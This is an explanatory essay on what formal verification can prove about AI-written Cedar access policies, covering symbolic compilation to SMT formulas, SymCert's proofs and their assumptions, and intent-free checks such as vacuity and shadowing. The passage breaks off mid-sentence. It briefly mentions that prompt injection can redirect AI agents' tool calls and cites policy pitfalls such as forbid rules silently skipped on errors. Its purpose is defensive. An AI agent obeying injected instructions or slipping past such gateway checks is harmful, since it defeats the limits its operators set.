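# What formal verification of AI-written security policies can and cannot certify

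## Security policies, the requests they decide, and how AI came to write them

An authorization policy is a set of rules that determines who may do what in a computer system, such as which records a nurse can read or who in a company can see salaries. Authentication first establishes, through a password or key, which person or program is making a request. The policy then determines whether the request is allowed. Mistakes in authorization are common. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that broken access control ranks first in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web-application weaknesses, and was found in every application tested for that list.

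People now use large language models to write such policies. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about a system for every possible input. It can check much of an AI-written policy, but it cannot by itself show that the policy is the one its owner wanted. The exact limits of the proofs depend on a few basic concepts, which the policy language Cedar has in a simple form.

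### How Cedar decides a request

Programmers have traditionally written access rules into application code as nested conditions. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) object that a programmer can easily leave out a "not", that an auditor has to read the whole application to find out who can do what, and that any change to permissions requires changing the program. They instead put the rules in a separate file, written in a purpose-built language called Cedar. The application sends each request to an engine, which uses the rules to decide whether to allow it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released the language and engine as open source in May 2023 (*Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023).

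Each request the engine decides has a principal (the person or program asking), an action, a resource to act on, and a context, meaning facts about the circumstances such as the time, the network address or a sum of money. Each rule has an effect, either permit or forbid, and a scope that limits the principals, actions and resources it covers. A rule may also have conditions, in which case it applies only if every "when" clause is true and every "unless" clause is false.

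Take a shop whose support staff issue refunds. An "agent" in this shop is a human member of staff. Some contractors also work there.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { principal.role == "agent" && context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 }
unless { context.managerApproved };
```

In plain English, the policy allows anyone whose role is agent to issue a refund of up to 500 dollars. It forbids anyone from issuing a refund above 100 dollars unless a manager has approved it.

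Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it, even if permit rules also match. It allows the request if only permit rules match, and denies it if no rule matches. An agent can therefore refund 80 dollars without approval, because the permit rule matches and the forbid rule does not. A refund of 300 dollars without approval matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. An approved refund of 700 dollars doesn't match the forbid rule, but Cedar still denies it because no permit rule matches. People can misread this last case. As AWS explains in *Understanding Cedar policies*, an "unless" clause on a forbid rule only switches that rule off and doesn't grant permission. Because forbid rules take priority, AWS lists a forbid rule with no conditions as an emergency stop for every action behind a gateway.

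Cutler and colleagues proved denial by default and the priority of forbid rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also tested the working engine against the Lean model on many random inputs. These theorems are about the engine and hold for any policy it runs, including one that lets contractors refund a million dollars.

Cedar's security documentation warns that the engine ignores any rule that raises an error during evaluation, for instance because the rule refers to an attribute that a particular user lacks. This is cautious for permit rules, since ignoring one cannot grant access, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

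### The schema and the permit set

The defence against such errors is the schema, which declares the types of users and resources a policy can refer to, their attributes, the actions, and which types each action applies to. Cedar's validator checks each rule against the schema before deployment. A rule that tests a user's "rank" fails validation if the schema gives users no such attribute.

The schema also fixes which requests are possible in the first place, and every proof about a policy ranges over that set. For the refund shop the set can be kept small enough to count. Let a request consist of a role (agent or contractor), an amount in whole dollars from 1 to 1,000, and a manager's approval or none. That makes 2 × 1,000 × 2 = 4,000 requests. (A real Cedar schema would admit far larger numbers, and a real shop would have more than one action. The small ranges are there so that a reader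 can check every count by hand.)

The shop wants agents to refund up to 500 dollars, with approval for anything above 100. Contractors should refund nothing. Spelled out over all 4,000 requests:

| Role | Amount in dollars | Manager's approval | Requests | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1–100 | With or without | 200 | Allow |
| Agent | 101–500 | With | 400 | Allow |
| Agent | 101–500 | Without | 400 | Deny |
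| Agent | 501–1,000 | With or without | 1,000 | Deny |
| Contractor | 1–1,000 | With or without | 2,000 | Deny |

The shop therefore wants to allow 600 requests. The requests that a policy actually allows form its permit set. Vatsa and colleagues define it, for a policy $P$ and the set $R$ of all requests that the schema admits, as

$$\mathrm{sem}(P) = \{\, r \in R : P \text{ permits } r \,\}.$$

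In the refund policy, the permit rule alone would allow 1,000 requests, since agents can request any of 500 amounts, with or without approval. The forbid rule matches 1,800 requests, but the permit rule would allow only 400 of them. The policy therefore allows 600 requests, as in the table.

Two policies are equivalent when their permit sets are equal, even if their text differs. For example, one could drop the forbid rule and write a single permit rule for agents, with the condition that the amount is at most 500 and that it is either at most 100 or approved, without changing the permit set. Comparing the wording of two policies, or judging one by its wording, therefore tells us little about access. With 4,000 requests, a program could check equivalence by trying them all. For realistic schemas, verification tools translate the policies into logical formulas and use a solver to check whether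 they are equivalent.

A permit set cannot express a limit on a series of requests, because Cedar judges each request without reference to earlier ones. An agent who wants to refund 500 dollars without asking a manager can issue five refunds of 100 dollars, all of which belong to the permit set. In the summer of 2026, AWS released a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier actions, such as a limit on a running total. Cedar's analysis tools do not work on policies with such conditions (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026), so a company that closes the loophole this way gives up the proofs those tools provide.

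### Who has AI write policies

Most organizations, including hospitals, universities and companies, already set out who may do what in requirement documents and policy manuals. Someone then has to translate that prose into a form that a computer can enforce. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports that doing this manually is slow and depends on experts, and that a single error can allow unintended access. The paper's system, built on freely available language models, processes 714 policy sentences in about 20 minutes on one local server.

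A newer reason is the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model acts by calling tools, for example to look up a customer or pay out a refund. The model may misinterpret a business rule, or an attacker may plant instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS therefore argues for treating the model as untrusted and setting its limits outside it, at the point its tool calls pass through. In AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, a gateway intercepts each call and a Cedar policy determines whether it goes ahead.

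The security, compliance and operations staff who know what limits a policy should set do not necessarily know how to write it in Cedar. On 3 March 2026 Amazon made generally available a feature that lets them describe the rules in English and converts the description to Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Automated checks screen the resulting policy before it takes effect.

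Programmers encounter AI-written policies through their coding assistants. AutoCedar, which Vatsa and colleagues presented in July 2026, turns a requirements document into a Cedar policy and comes as a plugin for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's Policy Autopilot instead drafts permissions based on the cloud services that an application's code calls (S&P Global, 2026). The weakness of this method is that if the code calls a service it should not, it will get permission to do so.

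The essay *Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI* describes a more conversational approach using the assistant Cursor. A person asks which rule permits a given request, then what would have to change to deny it, and then chooses among options such as a new forbid rule, a narrower "when" or an added "unless". The person remains responsible for that choice. Many developers may not work this carefully. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before it ships.

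### Intent, specification and policy

Verifying an AI-written policy requires something to verify it against, and it is easy to confuse what people want with what they have written down.

The intent is what the people responsible for a system want it to allow and deny, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is a formal statement of what the policy must allow or deny, exact enough for a program to check. The policy is the set of rules that the engine runs. Verification compares the policy with the specification, so it accounts for the intent only as far as the specification captures it.

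A policy in Amazon's own documentation does not match its stated requirement. The page that warns about "unless" clauses opens with a refund tool that is required to have a limit of 500 dollars or less, but the policy requires the amount to be less than 500. Cedar would therefore deny a refund of exactly 500 dollars. In the refund shop, the same mistake would wrongly deny one request out of 600, an agent's approved refund of 500 dollars. If someone had written "agents must be able to refund 500 dollars with approval" as a formal specification, a solver would find that request immediately. Without a specification, it would find no error, because the policy is valid Cedar and has no internal contradictions.

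Vatsa and colleagues explain why access control flaws are harder to detect than other security flaws. A program that writes past the end of its memory crashes or sets off a detector, so the flaw can be found without a policy that forbids it. But one user reading another user's record causes no crash that even a thorough search for bugs could detect. It is a defect only if it violates a policy about who should read what, and the code may never state that policy.

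Checking that a policy is well formed also cannot replace a specification. Habib and colleagues give the example of a sentence that lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, which a model turns into a well-formed rule granting access to the whole record. An earlier system of theirs ran five structural tests on each finished policy, and when they planted errors of this kind, the tests caught 9.2% of them.

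Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested whether AI-written Cedar policies were valid and whether they met their specifications. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 written requirements and a schema, then checked each resulting policy against a set of formal conditions that the models never saw. Over 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but about a third met every condition. Zhou and colleagues call those policies correct, while noting that correctness is relative to the conditions, which were largely written by an AI system.

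Suppose the refund shop does write a specification but forgets to restrict the requester's role. The specification allows a refund exactly when it is at most 100 dollars, or at most 500 dollars with a manager's approval. A model writes a policy to match, and a solver correctly proves that the two agree on all 4,000 requests. Because neither checks the role, half of the 1,200 requests the policy allows come from contractors.

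## How a policy becomes a formula that a solver can settle

According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, most development teams test particular cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, and this catches only the obvious mistakes. A program could try every request for the refund shop, but not for a real schema. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so a refund amount alone can take about 18 billion billion values, and a name can be a string of any length. Verification tools therefore treat the request as an unknown, like x in algebra, and translate the policy into a formula over such unknowns. Computer scientists call this translation symbolic compilation.

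### From rules to a formula

A request in the refund shop has three unknown parts. Write $r$ for the requester's role, $a$ for the amount and $m$ for the manager's approval, which is either true or false. (The shop has only one action, so the formulas can leave it out.) The compiler turns each rule into a condition on these unknowns. It joins the rule's scope and its "when" clauses with "and" ($\land$), and adds each "unless" clause with a "not" ($\lnot$) in front. The permit rule $p$ and the forbid rule $f$ become

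$$p = (r = \text{agent}) \land (a \le 500), \qquad f = (a > 100) \land \lnot m.$$

Since at least one permit rule must match and no forbid rule may, a policy with permit rules $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and forbid rules $f_1, \dots, f_k$ becomes the formula

$$A = (p_1 \lor \dots \lor p_n) \land \lnot (f_1 \lor \dots \lor f_k),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The refund policy has one rule of each sort, so $A = p \land \lnot f$.

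Suppose the shop wants a proof that nobody can ever refund more than 500 dollars. The tool negates this property and looks for a request that breaks it, which means values that make

$$A \land (a > 500)$$

true. It hands the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The theories are built-in rules for reasoning about numbers, strings, sets and so on.) Here there is no solution, because $p$ requires an amount of at most 500 and no number is both at most 500 and more than 500. That settles the question for every role, every amount and either state of approval, and the solver never had to try a single request.

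If the property is false, the solver finds a request that violates it. Say a manager believes that every refund above 50 dollars needs approval. The formula is now $A \land (a > 50) \land \lnot m$. The forbid rule blocks unapproved refunds above 100 dollars, so a solution needs an amount from 51 to 100. The solver might return a request in which an agent refunds 80 dollars without approval. The tool presents this request as a counterexample, and the manager can run it through the engine to confirm that Cedar allows it.

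The unknowns can take any value the schema allows, including values the shop's owner never thought about. Cedar's whole numbers can be negative, and the refund policy lets an agent refund minus 5 dollars. A solver would find such a request at once, but only if someone asked it to prove that every refund is at least 1 dollar.

### Unknown users, courses and groups

Most policies also depend on stored data about users and resources, which Cedar calls entities. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of an online learning platform whose policy lets any user take a course in the category "CS" with the level "100". A policy that denies every request would be useless, so the solver checks for this by looking for a request that the policy allows.

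The course $c$ is unknown, and so are the facts about it. The compiler represents those facts as functions that the solver may fill in as it likes. One of them, $\text{level}(c)$, gives the level of a course, and another, $\text{anc}(c)$, gives the set of categories that contain it, directly or through other categories. The formula is then

$$\text{CS} \in \text{anc}(c) \;\land\; \text{level}(c) = \text{"100"}.$$

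This covers every course catalogue the platform could have. The solver finds a solution with a course named "Lean 101", so the policy does not deny every request. The tool then builds a full example from that solution, in which a user named Alice asks to take Lean 101, which has level "100" and belongs to CS.

If the data is left blank, the solver can fill in data that could not exist. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires teams A and B to belong to each other. Cedar forbids circular group membership, so this condition can never hold. A solver that lacks this rule makes each team a member of the other and reports a violation that could never occur.

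The ban on circles could be written as "for every team, the team is not a member of itself", but formulas with "for every" make the problem undecidable. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and in practice the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues' compiler avoids "for every" by writing out the ban separately for each entity in a policy's footprint, which is the limited set of entities that the policy uses. For the condition about the two teams, the footprint is team A and team B. For a rule that checks whether the requester is among the readers of a to-do list, it is the requester, the list and the list's group of readers.

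The formula also has to reproduce how the engine handles errors, since Cedar ignores a rule that raises one. The compiler translates every expression into a term that is either "some" value or "none", which stands for an error, and a rule matches only if the result is "some true". Errors can still occur after validation, because the validator does not rule out sums too large for 64 bits. Suppose the refund shop forbids any refund where the amount plus a fee exceeds 500 dollars. A request with a large enough fee would make the addition fail, and Cedar would ignore the forbid rule. A solver can find this case because the formula includes it. Cedar's analysis library also has a query for whether a given rule can ever raise an error.

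### From a solution back to a request

SymCert is Torlak's framework, written in Lean, for building such analyses and proving their answers correct. Much of the difficulty was in the last step, which turns the solver's solution back into a request.

The Cedar engine works with a finite list of entities, but the solver's functions assign a value to each of infinitely many possible names. Those values can be nonsensical for names outside the policy's footprint. In the course example, the solver's solution put every category inside a category named "All", including "All" itself, which is a circle. The ban on circles did not prevent this because "All" is not in the footprint.

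SymCert first repairs the solution by keeping the solver's assignments for the entities in the footprint and removing every other entity from all groups. "All" then no longer contains itself, and the policy's decision stays the same because the policy never checks which groups contain "All". Next, SymCert reduces the data to a finite list. The solver describes each function as a finite table with one default value for all remaining names, so only finitely many entities occur in the policy, the request and those tables. SymCert keeps exactly these entities, so the counterexample contains every entity it refers to.

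Torlak notes that the earlier published translation of Cedar had no method for this step, so no one could prove that every reported violation corresponds to a request that could really happen.

### What SymCert proves

Two theorems describe the analysis that checks whether a policy denies everything. Let $C$ be the policy and $E$ the set of all inputs that fit the schema, where an input $e$ is a request together with entity data. Let $W(e, C)$ mean that $e$ is well-formed for $C$, meaning that the data contains every entity that the policy or the data refers to, and that group membership has no cycles. The analysis $D(C, E)$ returns "proved" or a counterexample.

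Soundness means that whatever the analysis certifies is true:

$$D(C,E) = \text{proved} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for all } e \in E \text{ with } W(e,C),\; C \text{ denies } e.$$

Completeness means that every violation it reports is real:

$$D(C,E) = \text{counterexample } e \;\Rightarrow\; e \in E,\; W(e,C) \text{ and } C \text{ allows } e.$$

Both theorems assume that the solver is correct. Cedar's Lean library contains matching pairs of theorems for the other standard questions, such as whether two policies are equivalent, whether one allows only what the other allows, and whether both ever allow the same request.

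All of these depend on the fact that the formula agrees with the engine. Filling in the unknowns with the details of an actual request makes the formula true exactly when the engine would allow that request. Torlak's team first tried to prove this directly in Dafny, another verification language, and ended up with roughly 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of Cedar. In Lean, Torlak splits the proof into two simpler facts. The first, reducibility, is that the compiler gives the same answer as the engine when nothing in the input is unknown. The second, interpretability, is that compiling a policy and then filling in the unknowns gives the same result as filling them in and then compiling. Given these two facts, the proof that the formula and the engine agree takes four lines.

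Proving the two facts took far longer. SymCert has 2,239 lines of working definitions (the model) and 21,747 lines of proof. The model took 158 hours and the proofs took 505. Most of that time went into the compiler, where the combination of error handling and aggressive simplification had introduced subtle bugs that the proofs exposed.

Nobody has to repeat this work for a new policy, and even adding a new kind of analysis takes little effort. Torlak wrote five analyses for an AWS service in 39 lines and proved them in another 512, all within one working day. When Cedar gained dates and durations, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert to cover them in eight days. On the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish, a typical query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, which is fast enough for a tool to check every draft that a language model produces.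 The demonstration tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications.

### What the proof takes for granted

SymCert relies on the solver being correct, and the 566 lines of Lean that interact with the solver have not been proved correct. If a faulty solver reported a violation that did not exist, the mistake would be easy to catch, because anyone can run the counterexample through the engine. A false "no solution" is more dangerous because there is no counterexample to check, and the tool would certify something untrue.

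The proof also covers only data that fit the schema, and it no longer applies if the schema changes. Cutler and colleagues show this with permissions for a code repository. One policy has separate rules for writing and for sorting incoming issues, and the other has a single rule for any action in a list of those two. A solver proves them equivalent. But Cedar lets a schema declare one action as a member of another. If someone later adds a new action under "write", the single rule covers it and the separate rules do not, so the policies are no longer equivalent even though neither has changed.

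Well-formed data must also have no dangling references, which are references to entities that the application did not supply. Torlak explains that almost any interesting property would fail without this assumption, but it is easy to violate in practice. Suppose the refund shop forbids refunds to customers whose record carries a fraud flag, and the solver proves that no flagged customer can get one. If the application sends a request that names a flagged customer but omits the customer's record, evaluating the forbid rule causes an error because the flag is missing. Cedar then ignores the rule, and the refund can go through.

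There is a different gap between the Lean code and the software that companies run. The theorems are about the Lean versions, but AWS wrote the production engine in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and its developers ported SymCert's analyses to Rust as well. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why this gap was not closed with a proof for the engine. The tools for verifying Rust code could not handle much of Rust's standard library. Running code generated from Lean would have meant a small pool of developers, hard debugging, and C code in which a compiler bug could create security holes.

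They rely instead on random testing against the Lean model, with millions of inputs. Purely random policies would mostly refer to things that do not exist, and so would test little except error handling. One of the generators therefore makes a schema first, then data that fit it, and then policies and requests about those data. The team found four bugs while proving the validator correct. Random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar, including six where the production authorizer and its model gave different results. The parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no Lean model, so only tests support its correctness. The service that analyses policies at AWS is tested the same way, with a daily comparison against SymCert. These tests are good evidence that the Rust code matches the model, but a weaker kind of evidence than the theorems.

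Cedar relies on the application to establish who is asking and to supply correct attributes. If the staff database wrongly lists a contractor as an agent, Cedar will treat the contractor as an agent. Cedar's security documentation gives the example of a rule that names the user "alice". If Alice leaves the company and a new employee gets the same username, the new employee inherits her permissions. Cedar's *Security requirement* on normalizing input also warns that a rule about a web address will not match the same address in capital letters. If it is a forbid rule, a user may be able to get around it by typing in capitals.

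The application must also call the engine before every refund and enforce its decision. If one screen in the shop's software pays out money without this check, every theorem about the policy remains true but does not prevent the payment.

### Why the policy language has to be limited

This kind of analysis works because Cedar leaves out many common programming language features, including general loops and side effects. Its policies therefore always finish, and the order in which the engine evaluates them does not affect the result. The compiler can go through a policy piece by piece and write a finite formula for it.

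Keeping policies analysable has meant rejecting features that people wanted. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to test every member of a set, for instance to allow access only if all port numbers in a request are at least 8000. If the policy itself lists the members, its author can write a comparison for each. If the set arrives with the request, the author can't know in advance how many comparisons to write. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and later revised it to make it easier to analyse. In May 2024 they rejected it after finding that even the revised version was not analysable. They considered permitting only comparisons with constants, but were unsure whether the operators would still be useful. An application can test the port numbers itself and pass the result to Cedar as a single true-or-false value, but Cedar's proofs don't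 cover that test because it is part of the application's code.

Because Cedar also evaluates each request on its own, a formula about a single request can describe everything a policy does. A daily limit on an agent's total refunds, by contrast, would depend on the agent's earlier requests, and there could be any number of those.

AWS's older policy language, IAM (Identity and Access Management), is simpler than Cedar but harder to analyse exactly. It controls access to Amazon's own cloud services and has no nested expressions, groups within groups or user-defined types. Torlak describes the translation that its analysis tool, Zelkova, uses as sound but not complete. If Zelkova certifies that no outsider can read a company's files, that is true, but a violation it reports may be a false alarm. For a security team, having to investigate false alarms is better than missing real violations.

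Unlike Cedar, Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, builds on Datalog, a logic language with recursive rules, and lets policy authors define their own ways of combining permissions. Cutler and colleagues point out that the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable, so an analyser like Cedar's would be difficult to build for Rego. A tool might still compare many particular Rego policies successfully, but it could not guarantee an answer for every pair.

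The best-known result of this kind in access control is older than any of these languages. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems whose permissions change over time. They represented the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the user or program has over the object. Commands change the table. For example, the owner of a file can give a colleague the right to read it, and a program can create a new file and become its owner. They asked whether, starting from a given table, some sequence of commands could ever cause a leak, which they defined as putting a certain right into a cell that did not have it before.

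No algorithm can determine for every system whether a particular right can leak. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. A chain of users, each of whom owns the next, represents the machine's tape. Rights that users hold over themselves record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one step of the computation. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and it was already known that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

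The question becomes decidable if each command may perform only a single operation, but Harrison and colleagues call such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in part of the argument about this case. The question is also decidable if no command can create new users or objects, though the computation may be impractically long. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into the general result, which rules out a single method that works for all systems but still allows proofs about individual systems and restricted classes.

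Cedar's analysis avoids the problem by considering every possible state of the data but not how one state leads to another. In the refund shop, a solver can prove that no request from someone with the contractor role will succeed. But if an agent can edit the staff database, a contractor might become an agent on Monday and issue refunds on Tuesday. The proof would still be correct, because that person would no longer have the contractor role.

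## Checks that need no statement of intent: contradictions, vacuous rules and shadowed rules

A solver can find some mistakes in a policy without knowing what anyone wants from it. If a rule can never apply, or another rule cancels it, its author probably made a mistake, whatever the rule was for. Intent-free checks for problems like these need only the policy and its schema, so developers can run them on any policy, including one that a language model drafted for a company with no written requirements.

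Each check is a short formula for the solver. We write a rule as $s \land c$, where $s$ is its scope and $c$ its conditions. As before, $p$ is a permit rule, $f$ is a forbid rule and $A$ is the whole policy.

| Check | The solver looks for a solution to | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rule | $s \land c$ | The rule never applies |
| Vacuous rule | $s \land \lnot c$ | The rule restricts nothing in its scope |
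| Permit shadowed by another permit | $p_1 \land \lnot p_2$ | $p_2$ already covers everything that $p_1$ matches |
| Permit cancelled by a forbid | $p \land \lnot f$ | $f$ blocks everything that $p$ matches |
| Idle forbid | $f \land (p_1 \lor \dots \lor p_n)$ | $f$ blocks nothing that a permit would allow |
| Complete denial | $A$ | The policy denies every request |
| Runtime error | $c$ evaluates to an error | The rule never raises an error |

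For the runtime error check, "no solution" is good news. In every other row it produces a warning.

### Rules that never apply and rules that restrict nothing

One of AWS's examples is a refund rule that applies only if a customer's tier equals both "Gold" and "Platinum". A tier has one value, so the formula has no solution and the rule never allows a refund. The author meant "or", and AWS notes that people and AI systems both make this mistake.

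Customer complaints usually reveal a contradictory permit rule quickly. A contradictory forbid rule is more dangerous because nobody notices the missing protection until they need it. Suppose the refund shop wants to block negative refunds and refunds above 500 dollars, and someone writes a forbid rule with the condition `context.amount < 1 && context.amount > 500`. No number satisfies both halves, so the rule blocks nothing.

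Writing "or" instead of "and" has the opposite effect. Another AWS rule gives a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is Platinum. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so everyone gets the discount. AWS considers such a rule a likely sign that the policy allows too much.

Cedar's validator catches the simplest contradictions without a solver. If a rule compares a job level, which is a number, with text, it warns that the comparison is always false. But it does not catch a rule that requires a tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", because each value is legitimate and only the combination is impossible.

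A rule can pass the vacuity check even though one of its limits does nothing. Say the shop wants agents to refund between 101 and 500 dollars, and the rule has this condition:

```
principal.role == "agent" &&
  (context.amount > 100 || context.amount <= 500)
```

Every amount is either above 100 or at most 500, so the part in brackets is always true. Contractors fail the condition as a whole, so it is not always true. The rule therefore passes the check, even though it lets agents make all 2,000 of their possible requests.

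Engineers who verify computer chips ran into a similar problem in the 1990s. They use model checking, in which a program determines whether a property holds in every state a design can reach. For example, the property that every request for memory gets an answer holds for a design that answers every request, but also for a broken design that never makes a request. Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that engineers have reason to be suspicious even when a check succeeds, because an error in the model or the property can produce a pass.

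Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM devised an efficient test for vacuous passes. They reported that about a fifth of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, however, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. They also worry that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

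Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe a vacuous property as one that would still hold if someone made it stricter, which means part of it has no effect. A Cedar rule can be tested the same way, by replacing one part of its condition with "true" and using the solver to check whether the permit set changes. If it doesn't, that part restricts nothing. This test would expose the useless limit on the amount in the rule for agents above.

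It would also expose a mistake described in One Cloud Please's *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a blog post on ways that Cedar policies go wrong. An author wants to give owners access to a resource unless it is restricted, and writes:

```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false
  && resource.isRestricted == false
```

Cedar treats the second line as part of the "else" branch, which is false anyway, so owners get in whether or not the resource is restricted. The rule passes the checks in the table because it can apply, it does not apply to everyone, and no other rule makes it pointless. The listed checks in Cedar Analysis, the tool AWS released as open source in June 2025, do not include a test for parts of a condition that have no effect, though AWS presents them as a starting point for others to extend.

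### Rules that other rules make pointless

Two rules that each make sense alone can still be a mistake together. If the refund shop has one rule that permits agents to refund up to 100 dollars and another that permits them to refund up to 500, the first rule has no effect. The solver detects this by searching for a request that the first rule matches and the second does not. It finds none, because no amount is both at most 100 dollars and above 500.

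A forbid rule can also make a permit rule have no effect. In another of AWS's examples, a permit rule allows refunds below 100 dollars for Gold customers, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. Since forbid rules take priority, no Gold customer can get a refund. A reader can easily miss this because Gold appears in the forbid rule only as one item in a list.

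Checks on forbid rules have to examine which requests a rule matches, because a forbid rule on its own allows nothing. If a tool compared two forbid rules by the requests they allow, it would find that neither allows any and report that the rules were equivalent, even if one blocked contractors and the other blocked large refunds. Cedar's analysis library therefore has separate queries about matching, which can compare a permit rule directly with a forbid rule. The library's Lean proofs of soundness and completeness also cover these queries, so a warning that a rule never matches is correct.

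Comparing rules in pairs is not always enough. Suppose three permit rules let agents refund up to 300 dollars, from 200 to 500, and from 100 to 400. The last rule is pointless, but neither of the others covers it alone. To find such cases, a tool has to compare each rule with all the others at once. A permit rule $p_i$ never changes a decision exactly when

$$p_i \;\land\; \lnot \bigvee_{j \neq i} p_j \;\land\; \lnot \bigvee_{k} f_k$$

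has no solution, which means that every request it matches is either allowed by another permit or blocked by a forbid. This is what it means for a rule to be shadowed.

Someone acting on these warnings should delete one rule at a time and rerun the check. If a policy contains the same permit rule twice, each copy is redundant because of the other, but deleting both would remove the access they grant.

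### What such checks have found

The idea of shadowing comes from firewalls, which decide whether to let each packet of network traffic through by applying the first matching rule in an ordered list. Suppose the first rule blocks all web traffic and the second accepts web traffic from the head office. The second rule is shadowed, meaning it never takes effect. If an administrator swaps the two rules, the firewall accepts web traffic from the head office and blocks all other web traffic, which is a normal way to write an exception.

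Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, built a tool that finds such relations between rules. They call a rule "shadowed" only if the earlier rule has the opposite effect, and they treat this as a critical error. If the earlier rule has the same effect, they call the later one redundant. They issue only a warning when a broad rule follows a narrow exception, because administrators often use this pattern deliberately. Cedar makes no such distinction because its rules have no order. In Cedar, a rule that forbids all web traffic would cancel the head office's permission wherever the rule appeared in the file.

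To measure how common these anomalies are, Al-Shaer and colleagues gave 12 network administrators written security requirements and asked them to write the firewall rules. One exercise used a single firewall and needed about 40 rules on average. The other used three firewalls and needed about 90. The tool then counted anomalies as a share of all rules:

| Administrator's experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
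|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Even the experts left a fair number of anomalies, but many were redundant rules, which slow a firewall down without changing what it lets through. The figures therefore don't measure how common security holes were. They don't measure correctness either, because the tool compared the rules with each other and not with the written requirements. A firewall with no anomalies could still fail to meet those requirements.

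Firewalls in long use can be much messier. Bhatt, Okita and Rao (2008) analysed large rule sets in production at Hewlett-Packard and describe firewalls with hundreds or thousands of rules, many of them partly or completely ineffective because administrators could no longer keep track of how the rules interacted.

Cedar policies are newer, and the published evidence about them is thinner. Torlak's demonstration tool checked Cedar's eight example applications for rules that always or never apply, rules that imply one another and rules that are equivalent. The examples contain 57 rules in total, and the tool needed 1,527 solver queries and less than half a minute to check them all. The possible mistakes it found in three of the applications were cases of shadowing or redundancy, two in each:

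| Application | Rules | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 2 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 2 |
| GitHub | 9 | 0 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 2 |
| HotelChains | 6 | 0 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 0 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 0 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 0 |

The findings are mostly in the larger policies, which is unsurprising because more rules make more pairs that might overlap. Two rules form one pair, but 15 form 105. It is more surprising that the tool found anything, since these policies are examples from the language's own developers. Torlak describes the overlaps as unintended, but that is her judgement, since the solver can only establish that they exist.

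### Why a forbid rule that raises an error fails to forbid

When a rule raises an error, Cedar decides as if that rule did not exist, according to a comment in its source code. A forbid rule that raises an error therefore blocks nothing.

One Cloud Please gives an example with two rules. A permit rule lets anyone connect to any machine on a network, and a forbid rule blocks connections to the administrators' machine unless the request's context has `viaAdminNetwork` set to true. The application sets this value to true for connections from the administrators' network and omits it for all others. When an outsider tries to connect to the administrators' machine, the missing value causes an error and Cedar ignores the forbid rule, so the permit rule lets the outsider in. Since connections from the administrators' network are exempt from the forbid rule, it never blocks anyone.

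Cedar's developers debated other ways of handling errors, according to the same comment in the source code. Denying every request on which any rule fails would have blocked the outsider, but then a single faulty rule could lock all users out of an application. An application can still apply the stricter behaviour, because the engine reports errors along with its decision. It is simpler to have the rule first test whether the value exists, with `context has viaAdminNetwork`. A missing value then makes the "unless" clause false, and the forbid rule applies.

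Ordinary testing can miss errors like this. The same post describes a permit rule that allows a login from the company's primary site or by an emergency account, but the rule's author has misspelled the attribute that marks the emergency account. Cedar does not evaluate the second half of an "or" if the first half is true, so logins from the primary site work and the error appears only when someone needs to use the emergency account from elsewhere.

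A correct schema lets the validator catch both mistakes before deployment. Validation cannot rule out missing records or oversized sums. The solver assumes no records are missing, so on a validated policy the runtime error check mainly searches for oversized sums.

The refund shop's rule about an amount plus a fee is a case in point. For an amount $a$ and a fee $b$, the solver looks for values with

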